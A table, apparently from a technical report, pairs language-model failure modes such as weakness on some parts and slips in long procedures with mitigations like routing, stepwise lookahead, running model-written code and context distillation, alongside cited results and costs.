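| The model answers alone where it is weak | Route those parts elsewhere | Confident failures fell from 60.0% to 14.3% (Wang) | 54.3% of parts escalated, and 38.7% of escalations unnecessary |
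| The model slips during a long procedure | Take one step at a time and look ahead when predictions differ | o4-mini solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles (Pushkin and Abbé) | At least 2,535 predictions per puzzle |
| The model slips during a long procedure | Run code that the model writes | Correct programs for a 32,767-move puzzle in a few trials (Lawsen) | Works only for tasks that a program can carry out |
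| The model acts correctly only with extra text in the prompt | Context distillation | Kept much of the benefit on problems the model already solved over 60% of the time (Hao and colleagues) | Requires training, and the teacher must benefit from the text |
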